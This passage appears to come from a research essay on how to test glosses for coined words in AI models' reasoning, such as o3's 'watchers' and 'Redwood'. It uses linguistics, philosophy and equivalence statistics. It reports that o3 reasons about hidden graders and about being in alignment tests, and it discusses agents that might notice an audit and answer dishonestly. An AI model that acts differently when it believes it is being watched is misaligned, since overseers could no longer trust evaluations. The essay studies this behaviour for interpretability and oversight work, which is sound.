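| GPT-3 Davinci (OpenAI) | 72.9% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| People | 91.7% | 96.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |

Without the definitions, PaLM scored 52.0% and 51.9%, about the same as guessing. The paired sentences differ only in the deciding word, so the rest of the text can't reveal the answer. Real transcripts rarely come in such pairs. A team could first test the masked passages on a separate group of readers, and keep only the passages on which those readers do no better than chance. The team would need to set this rule in advance, and its result would apply only to passages that are ambiguous without the word.

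Models had particular trouble when a familiar word took on a new meaning. PaLM's accuracy on the Winograd examples was 78.6% with invented words against 75.6% with redefined ones, and on WinoGrande it was 68.5% against 60.4%. PaLM also did worst on the longest quarter of definitions. So in 2023 a gloss could easily fail because the model reading it wasn't good enough.

The best readers have since largely overcome this problem. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. A team should therefore still check its reader on definitions known to be right before using it to judge a gloss.

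Long transcripts may be harder than these questions, because other text can override a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, for example, to read "letter" as "mouse". The model then tended to finish a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey with "letter". But one ordinary sentence about a mouse, placed between the instruction and the question, made the model prefer "mouse" again. The team testing the gloss can reduce this risk by giving it after the transcript, immediately before the question.

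### When the reader shares the model's habits

A reader from the same family as the tested model may predict its behaviour well because it would do the same thing itself. Its higher accuracy on the masked passages leaves less room for the gloss to help. The same can happen with a strong reader. In Hong and Roth's experiments with model judges, explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The team should report each reader's results separately, because a small gain may be due to the reader's skill rather than a poor gloss.

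Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special insight into itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. When both were trained on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations had an advantage over explanations by models from other families, but of only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their scale of possible improvement. The first experiment tested predictions and the second tested explanations, so both results could be right. The safest way to test a gloss is to use readers from other model families.

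Even these readers don't provide fully independent evidence, so three models that agree on a prediction may share a misunderstanding. On questions about invented trade vocabulary, with the definitions withheld, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been 29%. Asking one reader repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because for 93 of its 229 errors, DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

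Habits that models share can also make a gloss look clearer than it is. If the gloss is a machine-only synonym such as "lack", another model might make excellent predictions from it while a human auditor learns nothing. People therefore need to make some of the predictions, for example in 20 contexts from each held-out environment. Models aren't reliable substitutes, since Hong and Roth's model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time.

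## Deciding whether word and gloss are equivalent

After the substitution test, the team decides whether "watchers" and its gloss are close enough to count as equivalent. It marks a held-out context as positive if the model does what the gloss predicts, such as searching for a scoring script, in most of its 20 continuations. In an invented example, 62% of contexts are positive with "watchers", 58% with the gloss, 35% with "onlookers" (the word's ordinary meaning) and 31% with the word removed. The gloss reproduces (58 − 31) ÷ (62 − 31), or 87%, of the increase that "watchers" produces over having no word, and "onlookers" reproduces 13%.

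Whether 87% is good enough depends on what the team means by "equivalent" and on how large the true difference could be, since 400 contexts are only a sample.

### Five standards

The standards below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Word and gloss have the same | Suits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Referent | Working out who or what one transcript is about | "The scoring script" may fit one environment and no other |
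| Truth value in every sentence | Writing a glossary for people who read transcripts | Plans and questions are neither true nor false |
| Effect on a listener's beliefs | Auditing a model's reasoning | Beliefs are hard to measure |
| Effect on actions | Predicting what a model will do | Different beliefs can lead to the same action |
| Distribution of continuations | Showing that a word does nothing beyond what its gloss says | Even ordinary synonyms fail |

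Two expressions can refer to the same thing without anyone knowing it. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the example of the Evening Star and the Morning Star, which are both the planet Venus. Astronomers had to discover this by observation, so the two names can't have the same meaning. The same distinction applies to general terms. Even if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" doesn't mean "creature with a kidney".

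Under a stricter standard, which Quine takes from Leibniz, synonyms can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true. Quine points out that how strict this standard is depends on which sentences the language contains. If the language has only plain statements of fact, the heart and kidney phrases pass, because they are true of the same animals. Swapping them can change whether a sentence is true only if the sentence is about what must be so, or what would have been so in other circumstances.

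Suppose the only outside grader in every environment happens to be a scoring script. "The scoring script" can then replace "watchers" in every plain statement without making it false. But the same replacement would make nonsense of a sentence such as "even if there were no script, watchers could read the logs", so the held-out contexts should include some reasoning with "if" and "would".

Quine argued against this solution because "necessarily" separates synonyms from accidental matches only for someone who already knows which sentences are true by meaning alone, and that was what he wanted to explain. A team testing a gloss has a more modest aim, and Quine himself says that for most purposes, the closest we need to get to synonymy is for two expressions to be true of the same things.

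### Same belief or same action

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) had to choose whether to judge equivalence by belief or by action when they tried to translate messages between artificial agents. They trained agents to play games, such as driving two cars across an intersection when neither can see the other. The agents sent each other lists of numbers, which the researchers called neuralese. The researchers wanted a dictionary that paired each message with a short phrase from people who had played the same game.

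An example with three shapes shows that the translation that gives a listener the right belief can be the opposite of the one that leads to the right action. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener hears a message about a shape and must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match it. The best translation of "hexagon" seems to be "many", which gives the listener the most accurate idea of the shape. But in this game only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, "large", so a translator who cared only about the lever would have to mislead the listener about the shape.

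Andreas and colleagues chose belief, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They scored a translation by how far it changed what a listener would believe about the speaker's situation:

q = average over contexts of D(belief after the message ‖ belief after the translation)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers the contexts in which the message is likely to occur, so a translation has to work in all of them.

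They also proved that preserving beliefs limits the damage a translation can do to actions. If q is at most D, a listener who always chooses the best action given its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof covers only simple games with one message and one action, and even there the bound is loose. In an invented example, a listener thinks an outside grader is 80% likely and a supervisor 20% likely after "watchers", but 90% and 10% after the gloss. The divergence is about 0.044, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.30. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.10, the divergence would have to be at most 0.005.

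The two standards also gave different results in the driving game. When the researchers' dictionary was used to translate people's messages for the agents, the agents correctly identified which of two situations the speaker faced 61% of the time. With a rival dictionary, which chose the most common message in the same situation, they were right 45% of the time, worse than the 50% for random translations. Yet the cars completed 67% of games with either dictionary.

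The rival dictionary's poor result suggests that it is risky to gloss a coined word with what an English speaker would usually write in its place, because the most common phrase in a situation may give very little information about that situation.

An auditor should generally prefer the standard of belief. If a model writes "watchers" and then runs the slow test, she wants to know whether it was thinking of a hidden grader or its supervisor. The team can get some evidence by stopping the model after each version of the text, asking who might check its work, and comparing the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers. The question may prompt the model to think about being checked, so the team should ask it in every arm. The standard of action is enough for someone who only needs to predict whether the model will run the test.

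### Glosses that no behaviour can separate

Quine later argued that behaviour may never settle what a word means. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but the speaker might be referring to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or to a rabbit's attached parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" helps only if the linguist has already translated "same", and a different translation of "same" could make the answers fit any of the three meanings.

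*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides Quine's thesis into two claims: that several conflicting translations can fit all the observable evidence and, more surprisingly, that there is then no fact about which is right. Philosophers still dispute both. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

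"Watchers" might similarly mean "whatever grades my output" or "the grading of my output". A model that expects one also expects the other, and no experiment in the running example could tell the two glosses apart. This doesn't matter to an auditor, because she would draw the same conclusions from either. The log-keeping job can, however, distinguish hidden graders from supervisors. If the team can't think of any situation that would distinguish two glosses, it can report both as variants of the same answer.

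### When a correct gloss changes what the model does

Almost no gloss can meet the strictest standard, which requires the model to have the same distribution of continuations after the gloss as after the word. Quine remarked that no two expressions share all their associations, and a language model learns associations from an enormous amount of text.

*Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rewording can matter. The researchers gave LLaMA 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, the start of a sentence about a famous person or place, such as one about a visitor passing a classroom where Albert Einstein is speaking. The model continued until it wrote an answer they had chosen beforehand, such as "relativity". GPT-5.2, told to keep the meaning exactly the same, then reworded the text just before the answer. In one sample, "He's talking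 about the theory of" became "He's going on about the principle of".

The researchers measured the model's confidence in the original answer before and after the rewording, using log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A fall of 1 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%. Confidence fell by more than 1 in 82.4% of samples for LLaMA and in 52.9% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. In those DeepSeek samples, the average fall was about 3.17, which would lower 50% to 4%.

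When the researchers replaced Einstein with someone called James, "relativity" was still more likely for LLaMA after the original wording than after the new one, by 2.24 on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the words carry hidden connotations, and say they can't rule out that the model chooses them on purpose to help it reach the answer.

There are simpler explanations. "Theory of" often comes before "relativity" in ordinary English, and another sample ends in "the Houses of", where almost any reader would expect "Parliament". GPT-5.2 replaced that phrase with "the UK". It also changed "published in the" to "presented at the", which means something different. The experiment was also small. All the percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 samples or a small multiple of 17.

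The researchers' sample selection probably exaggerates the effect. They kept a passage only if LLaMA went on to write the chosen answer, so they compared wording that had already led to the answer with wording that had not been selected this way. A team testing a gloss would make the same mistake if it picked contexts because the model did something striking after "watchers". It should choose contexts without looking at what follows.

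Even allowing for this, a different wording can clearly change the next few words a model writes while keeping roughly the same meaning, so unequal behaviour doesn't prove that a gloss is wrong. The 4-point gap between "watchers" and its gloss is no larger than the gap between "deadline" and its definition in the earlier control.

### Sentences about words and beliefs

In some sentences, a gloss can't replace the word, however good the gloss is. The simplest cases are sentences about the word itself, which Mel'čuk's rule already exempts. Quine also mentions phrases such as "bachelor of arts", where "bachelor" is only part of a longer expression. The team can write a rule before the test that excludes both kinds.

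Passages about beliefs are harder to deal with. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, but Lois Lane believes things about Superman that she doesn't believe about Clark Kent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains that swapping the names in a report of her beliefs would make her seem to contradict herself, though she isn't being irrational.

The same thing may happen with true synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* describes a puzzle from the philosopher Mates. Nobody doubts that whoever believes lawyers are wealthy believes lawyers are wealthy, but a philosopher might well doubt that whoever believes lawyers are wealthy believes attorneys are wealthy. If so, "attorneys" can't safely replace "lawyers" even though the words mean the same thing.

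The logician Alonzo Church replied that this philosopher's doubt is about the words. He argued that the two sentences would have the same translation in a language with a single word for "attorney" and "lawyer", so nobody could believe one and doubt the other. Tyler Burge objected that a doubt about the words becomes a doubt about lawyers once someone accepts that "attorney" applies to attorneys. The encyclopedia supports Church's view, because a person may not know what "attorney" means.

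A model's reasoning could easily contain a similar sentence, such as "I'm not sure that watchers are whatever grades my output from outside the task." If the gloss replaced "watchers", the sentence would express doubt that something is itself. That would be a strange sentence for the model to continue from, so any change in its behaviour would be weak evidence about the gloss. The team can avoid this problem without settling the philosophical argument by marking sentences that report a belief or doubt about watchers before it runs the test, and giving their results separately.

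### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A high p-value doesn't show that word and gloss are equivalent, because a small experiment often gives one even when there is a real difference. Many researchers would compare 62% with 58% using an ordinary significance test. With 200 contexts in each arm, the p-value is about 0.41, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If that result counted as equivalence, a team could make its gloss more likely to pass by collecting less data.

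Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, compare heart rates in two small groups and get a p-value of 0.28. They had set 3 beats per minute as the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and the data can't rule out a larger difference.

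Both articles recommend a procedure called two one-sided tests, which researchers have long used to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It starts by assuming that a difference large enough to matter exists, and asks whether the data can rule it out:

1. The team fixes the equivalence margin in advance, here 10 percentage points in either direction.
2. It tests whether the data rule out that the gloss lowers the rate by 10 points or more.
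3. It tests whether the data rule out that the gloss raises the rate by 10 points or more.
4. It accepts equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same decision. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the gloss passes. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error at one end. For two independent arms with n contexts each, the interval is approximately:

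(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ is the rate after "watchers" and p₂ the rate after its replacement. The invented results come out as follows, in percentage points:

| In place of "watchers" | Contexts per arm | Difference | 90% interval | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 200 | −4 | −12.1 to +4.1 | No |
| Gloss | 400 | −4 | −9.7 to +1.7 | Yes |
| "onlookers" | 400 | −27 | −32.6 to −21.4 | No |
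| Nothing | 400 | −31 | −36.5 to −25.5 | No |

The gloss fails with 200 contexts and passes with 400, although the measured difference is the same. Failing with 200 doesn't show that the gloss is wrong, because the interval also includes zero. Lakens calls such a result undetermined, and the right response is to collect more data. By contrast, the whole intervals for "onlookers" and for deletion lie far outside the margin.

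The 87% estimate for the share of the gap closed is also uncertain. With 400 contexts in each arm, its 90% interval runs from about 70% to 104%. If a team reports only the share, readers can't tell that another sample could easily have given 75%.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest difference that wouldn't change what anyone does with the gloss. Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists and that researchers should state their margin prominently and justify it. In one of their examples, a drug halves a muscle's force, and acid buildup is the suspected cause. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they propose a margin of 0.1, because a smaller change couldn't explain the weakness.

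The team can reason in the same way from the size of the word's effect. Deleting "watchers" changes the rate by 31 points, so a margin of 10 allows the gloss to lose about a third of the effect. If deletion had changed the rate by only 6 points, the same margin would be useless, because deleting the word could pass as equivalent to keeping it. The margin should always be small enough that deletion fails the equivalence test. The "deadline" control sets a lower limit on the margin. If replacing "deadline" with a definition that everyone accepts changes the rate by 4 points, a margin of 3 would reject most correct glosses.

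Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. This is a reasonable way to start in a new field, but it gives the widest margin to the team with the least data. An auditor who relies on the gloss needs a margin based on the consequences of being wrong.

A narrower margin requires many more contexts. If word and gloss have exactly the same effect, the team needs about 400 contexts per arm for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 10 points, and about 1,600 with a margin of 5. If the gloss lowers the rate by 4 points, it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing the 10-point test with 400 contexts per arm. A team that expects the change of wording to lower the rate slightly therefore needs a larger sample.

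### Contexts that aren't independent

The calculation above treats the two arms as if they used different contexts. The substitution test uses the same contexts in both arms, so the team can compare each context with itself. Suppose 36 of the 400 contexts are positive only with "watchers", 20 are positive only with the gloss, and the rest give the same result with both. The gloss still has 16 fewer positives, a difference of 4 percentage points, but the interval shrinks to between −7.1 and −0.9.

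This interval lies inside the margin and excludes zero. The gloss therefore has a real effect on behaviour that is too small to matter, which Tomek and colleagues and Lakens both treat as a good result. A team that relied on an ordinary significance test would have rejected the gloss because the data were precise enough to detect this small effect.

The team has to calculate the interval from contexts rather than individual continuations, which also makes it wider. The 20 continuations of each transcript share everything up to the cut, so they provide little information about how the gloss works in other transcripts. If the team counted each of the 8,000 continuations per arm as a separate context, the interval would be only −5.3 to −2.7.

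Contexts from the same environment may resemble each other too. A common correction divides the number of contexts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of contexts per environment and ρ is the correlation, within an environment, in how much the gloss changes behaviour. With 100 contexts from each of four environments, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 400 contexts to the equivalent of about 67 independent ones. The paired interval widens to between −11.5 and +3.5, so the gloss no longer passes.

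That is still optimistic, because four environments are too few to estimate the variation between environments well. If the team wants to claim only that its gloss works on these four kinds of task, it can treat them as fixed and report a result for each. For a claim about tasks nobody has examined yet, more environments will help much more than more transcripts from the same ones.

### Testing many glosses

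Each equivalence test has up to a 5% chance of passing a gloss whose true difference is as large as the margin. If a team tries ten such glosses and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of glosses. For ten glosses, each one-sided test uses a 0.5% level, which corresponds to a 99% interval. In the running example, the paired interval widens to −8.8 to +0.8 and still passes, before any allowance for similar contexts. The unpaired interval widens to −12.9 to +4.9 and fails.

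The team doesn't need this correction for the frozen gloss, because they committed to it before seeing any results. They also don't need it when a single gloss has to pass all of several tests, for instance on whether the model breaks a rule and on whom it tries to satisfy, because requiring every test to succeed makes a false pass less likely. The correction is necessary when any one success out of many would count.

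Two glosses can also differ from each other by more than the margin and still both pass. If the rate is 62% after the word, 55% after one gloss and 69% after another, both glosses could pass in a large enough sample, even though they are 14 points apart. An equivalence test alone is a poor way to choose between rival glosses, so the team should compare them directly in the situations where it expected them to lead to different behaviour.

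### Certifying terms that agents share

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, February 2026) presents a protocol that uses similar statistics to check whether two agents mean the same thing by a word. It addresses failures such as one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases" when the two disagree about which cases are high-risk. The protocol builds on Quine's idea that we can tell what a speaker means from which situations prompt them to say yes and which prompt them to say no.

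The protocol shows both agents the same events and asks whether a term applies. Each agent can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and a public ledger records the answers so that outsiders can check them. It then counts the events on which both took a side (k) and those on which they contradicted each other (c). Because the events are only a sample, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, known as the Wilson bound:

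u = [r + z²/2k + z√(r(1 − r)/k + z²/4k²)] ÷ (1 + z²/k)

Here r is the observed rate, c/k, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The protocol certifies the term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents took sides often enough. A few comparisons without a contradiction aren't sufficient. After 20, u is still about 12%, and it takes 52 to bring u below 5%.

Agents then use only certified terms for important decisions. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with six colour words and a threshold of 5%:

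| How far the agents' meanings differ | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderately | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Completely | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The protocol reduced disagreement by 72% when meanings differed moderately and by 96% when they differed completely. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because the protocol certified no terms in 95 of those 100 runs. This was correct, but it left the agents with no shared vocabulary for important decisions.

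The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model to apply six content-moderation labels differently. With a threshold of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and disagreement fell by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. The size of this reduction is very uncertain because the test used 50 held-out events. Two terms therefore allow at most 100 comparisons, and 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. The test does show that the protocol runs on real language models.

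A team could adapt the protocol to a gloss by describing situations and asking the model whether "watchers" applies to each, then asking a separate reader whether the gloss does. The situations might include a hidden scoring script, a manager in the story and a program that reruns tests. This would test whether the word and the gloss apply to the same things, which is one of the weaker standards of equivalence. It also relies on the model's judgement of a word in its prompt, and o3 failed to recognise its own vocabulary when it appeared in a prompt.

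The choice of situations matters because two agents count as agreeing when both say that a label doesn't apply. If one agent applies a label to 3% of events and the other never applies it, they contradict each other only 3% of the time. With enough events, the label would pass a 5% threshold even though one of them never uses it. For "watchers", the gloss should apply in about half of the situations, and many of the rest should be near misses.

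Certification's guarantee also applies to each term individually, so if an operator checks 100 terms that should all fail, about five could pass by chance. Two agents may also agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and "cold hands" would raise the same problem.

Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly during the audit. They think cheating is probably beyond current systems, because an agent would have to notice the audit, answer consistently and switch back later. That seems too optimistic, given that o3 already reasons about hidden graders. They suggest auditing at random times as models improve.

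Words that depend on context are a greater concern. "Sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. The term can pass if both agents switch between the two meanings in the same way, but it fails if only one does. The overall rate of contradiction doesn't show which kind of event caused the failure.

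## Words with several senses and words whose meaning shifts

The gloss for "watchers" passed on the 400 pooled contexts, where the behaviour followed in 62% of contexts after the word and 58% after the gloss. An average can hide a failure, so the team also looks at each held-out environment. In these invented results, the gloss fails badly in the bargaining game:

| Environment | After "watchers" | After the gloss | Difference | Positive only with "watchers" | Positive only with the gloss |
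|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding job | 62% | 64% | +2 | 4 | 6 |
| Log-keeping job | 62% | 63% | +1 | 4 | 5 |
| Web research | 62% | 64% | +2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bargaining game | 62% | 41% | −21 | 25 | 4 |
| All four | 62% | 58% | −4 | 36 | 20 |

A bargaining context counts as positive if the model usually changes an offer after drafting it. If deleting the word lowers the rate to 31% in every environment, the gloss reproduces only 10 of the 31 percentage points of the word's effect in the bargaining game, but the whole effect in the other three environments.

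### Telling a second sense from chance

With 100 contexts per arm, the standard error of the difference in the bargaining game is:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) ≈ 0.069

The standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so the 21-point gap is about three standard errors. If word and gloss had the same effect, a gap at least that wide would occur about once in 400 tries. The team looked at four environments, which raises the probability of finding such a gap by chance in at least one of them to about 1%.

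This calculation assumes a perfect gloss, but the pooled result suggests that the gloss lowers the rate by about 4 points. If it did so in every environment, the bargaining game would still fall another 17 points short, or about 2.5 standard errors. The probability of a shortfall that large in at least one of four environments is about 3%, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The difference is clearer when each context is compared with itself. Replacing the word with the gloss changed the result in 29 bargaining contexts, and in 25 of them the behaviour disappeared. In 29 tosses, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about once in 10,000 tries. The 90% interval for the difference in bargaining runs from −29 to −13 points, entirely outside the equivalence margin of 10 points, while the intervals for the other three environments lie inside it.

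Something other than a second sense can also cause a real gap. The bargaining game may be unusually sensitive to long phrases, so the team checks whether replacing "deadline" with its definition changes offers there too. The 25 contexts may also share one stock phrase.

If neither explains the gap, the team reads the contexts. Suppose 19 of the 25 involve players outside the deal who can see the offers, and the text that follows expresses concern about what these players will do next. "Watchers" might then mean "the other players who can see my offers". This is only a hypothesis, because the team drew it from the same contexts it is meant to explain. The true gap is probably smaller than 21 points, because the team singled out the worst of four results.

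### Ambiguous, general or vague

A word can apply to two kinds of thing without having two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "uncle", which covers a mother's brother and a father's brother. The word is general, because its one meaning doesn't specify the side of the family. "Bat" is ambiguous, because it can mean an animal or an unrelated piece of sports equipment. "Bald" is vague, because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

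Some linguists use "vague" for what the encyclopedia calls general. In *Ambiguity and vagueness*, Kennedy treats both ambiguity and vagueness as kinds of uncertainty about interpretation, but keeps them apart because they matter to theories of meaning in different ways. An ambiguous coined word needs a list of senses, a general one needs a single gloss that is broad enough, and a vague one needs a single gloss with a note about borderline cases.

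Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* collects the tests that linguists use to separate ambiguity from generality. One test applies a single use of a word or phrase to two people and checks whether it can mean something different for each. "Toss down" is ambiguous because it can mean to eat quickly or to throw to the ground. "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can mean that both men ate or that both threw their food, but not that one ate and the other threw, except as a joke. "Uncle" is general, so "Morton and Oliver are uncles" is true even if one is an uncle through a sister and the other through a brother.

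Another test is whether you can apply a word to something and also deny that it applies without contradicting yourself. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but could be true of a river bank, while "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true, even of someone who is an aunt on only one side of the family. A third test, from Aristotle, is to look for one definition that covers every use and to call the word ambiguous only if none can be found. The definition can't just join two meanings with "or", since "financial institution or river side" would then make "bank" unambiguous.

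These tests rely on a native speaker's ear, and a coined word has no human native speakers. Asking the model is risky too, given how poorly o3 recognised its own vocabulary. The team can instead turn the test with Morton and Oliver into an experiment on behaviour. It collects 40 bargaining contexts in which there are signs of an outside scorer and other players can also see the offers. It cuts each one at "watchers", samples 20 continuations, and has scorers record whom the model takes into account. For comparison, it does the same with a phrase that clearly covers both groups. The numbers are invented:

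| Text at the cut | Only the scorer | Only the players | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "watchers" | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| "anyone who can see my offers" | 210 | 190 | 400 |

Half of the model's continuations after the general phrase cover both groups. After "watchers", nearly all cover only one, just as English speakers nearly always pick one sense of "toss down". This favours two senses for "watchers". A single broad gloss would be the better explanation if about 400 of the continuations after "watchers" had also covered both groups.

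The test fails when one possible sense contains the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. If one person saw a male and another saw a female, "They both saw a dog" is true in the broad sense, whether or not a narrow sense exists. Zwicky and Sadock show that tests of this type always make such a word look general rather than ambiguous. "Watchers" would have the same problem if it sometimes meant "anyone who can see my output" and sometimes only "outside graders", because graders can see the output too.

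Contradictions are more useful here. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, while "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" doesn't. So the team could search for passages where the model says that the user will read something but no watchers will. Such passages would show that "watchers" has a narrow sense that excludes the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even good speakers can struggle to tell apart two senses that overlap this much.

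Small wording changes can also affect the results. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds like a joke about two meanings of "dissertation", but the oddness mostly disappears in "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". A team should try several sentence patterns before deciding that a word is ambiguous. Vagueness needs separate checks, and *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* contrasts the contradiction test with one that the philosopher Peirce proposed for vagueness.

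### How o3's terms changed

As o3's training went on, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" came to refer more often to something outside the task's story. OpenAI concludes that the terms changed meaning, but its counts could also be explained by o3 reasoning more about scoring and oversight in general, which it did during the same training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. If "watchers" had meant "anyone who observes" all along, it would still have referred to outside graders more often once o3 was reasoning about them more. Similarly, a doctor who moves from a children's ward to a geriatric ward will use "patient" for older people without the word changing meaning.

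A team with access to both checkpoints can tell these explanations apart by giving each checkpoint the same unfinished passage. Suppose the passage mentions a supervisor, hints at a hidden test and ends at "watchers". If the early checkpoint then writes about the supervisor and the late one writes about the hidden test, the word may have changed its meaning. But the late checkpoint may be more likely to write about hidden tests whatever the word, so the team repeats the experiment with "observers" in place of "watchers". If the two checkpoints differ just as much after that ordinary word, the difference has little to do with "watchers".

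"Redwood" looks more like a general word for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five environments that OpenAI examined, o3 wrote it more often than "OpenAI". Its odder uses involved names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when the model was thinking about similar tasks that may never have existed. The environments came from Apollo Research. A model that uses "Redwood" to say who wrote these tests is therefore wrong if the word means the organisation Redwood Research, but may be right if it means something like "AI safety testing".

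One way to test this is to find a passage where the model knows that another organisation wrote the test. If "Redwood" means "Redwood Research", the model should stop using the word for that test, whereas under the broader gloss it should continue. The range of uses may be even wider, because OpenAI chose the five environments for technical reasons.

o3 also seems to ignore some distinctions that matter to researchers. In one transcript from the log-keeping environment, it considers how "the evaluation" might score its answer and then how "the training environment" might do so. In a survey transcript, it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Researchers also tried to steer the model's internal activity towards "evaluation" or "deployment", with mixed results. On some tests, steering in either direction removed the misbehaviour. OpenAI takes this as support for its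 view that the contrast between evaluation and deployment is the wrong concept for this model. If so, a gloss such as "the people evaluating me before deployment" would add a distinction that the word doesn't carry.

### Does "Myself" name a separate persona?

o3 often writes "Myself" where English would use "I". One researcher who has studied its transcripts thinks the word fairly consistently names the voice that writes the chain of thought, as distinct from ChatGPT, the assistant that answers the user. Another had the same idea at first but came to doubt it. Every use the sceptic had seen was either in a nonsensical string or interchangeable with "I" or "we".

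A passage by o3 that OpenAI published contains evidence both for and against reading "Myself" as a separate persona. o3 writes that "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", which fits a separate persona, because the analysis channel is where the model writes its reasoning. A few sentences later, it writes "Myself as ChatGPT", which uses the same word for the assistant. In another environment, it writes "Myself want to pass", where "I" would work.

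The researcher who believes in the separate persona later released a few more transcripts. In one, o3 reasons about how ChatGPT would answer a question, as if ChatGPT were someone else. This is reasonable evidence that o3 can separate the two voices, but o3 calls the reasoning voice "I" and "we" in the excerpt, so it doesn't help much in interpreting "Myself". The system prompts also begin with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, which gives it another reason to use that name. According to the researcher, the clearest cases come from a prisoner's dilemma game, but only a few transcripts could be released.

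A substitution test could help settle this. The best contexts would have a rule that applies only to the final answer, such as one that lets the model calculate a price but not reveal it. The team would cut the text at "Myself" and compare how the model continues after that word and after three replacements, "I", "the part of me that reasons privately" and "ChatGPT". If "Myself" names the reasoning voice, the model should go on to calculate the price about as often as it does after the phrase about private reasoning. If "Myself" just means "I", the continuations should match those after "I". The team should report the bargaining and prisoner's dilemma games separately, because "Myself" could name a persona there and be an ordinary pronoun elsewhere.

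### Repeated strings and single words

The same two researchers partly agree about repeated strings. The researcher who sees a persona in "Myself" accepts that identical repeated strings probably do nothing, but rejects the stronger claim that the words in them never do anything. This researcher places fifty repetitions of "marinade illusions" and a phrase like "watchers might check" at opposite ends of a scale, with many hard cases between them. The sceptic agrees that removing the odd words entirely would probably harm the model, but thinks that the plausible uses and the pointless loops both come from a poorly controlled training process, because o3 often switches between them.

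Later evidence suggests that meaningful words and loops can occur together. Apollo Research found that 5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, but they were more common when the model's reasoning had degraded into loops.

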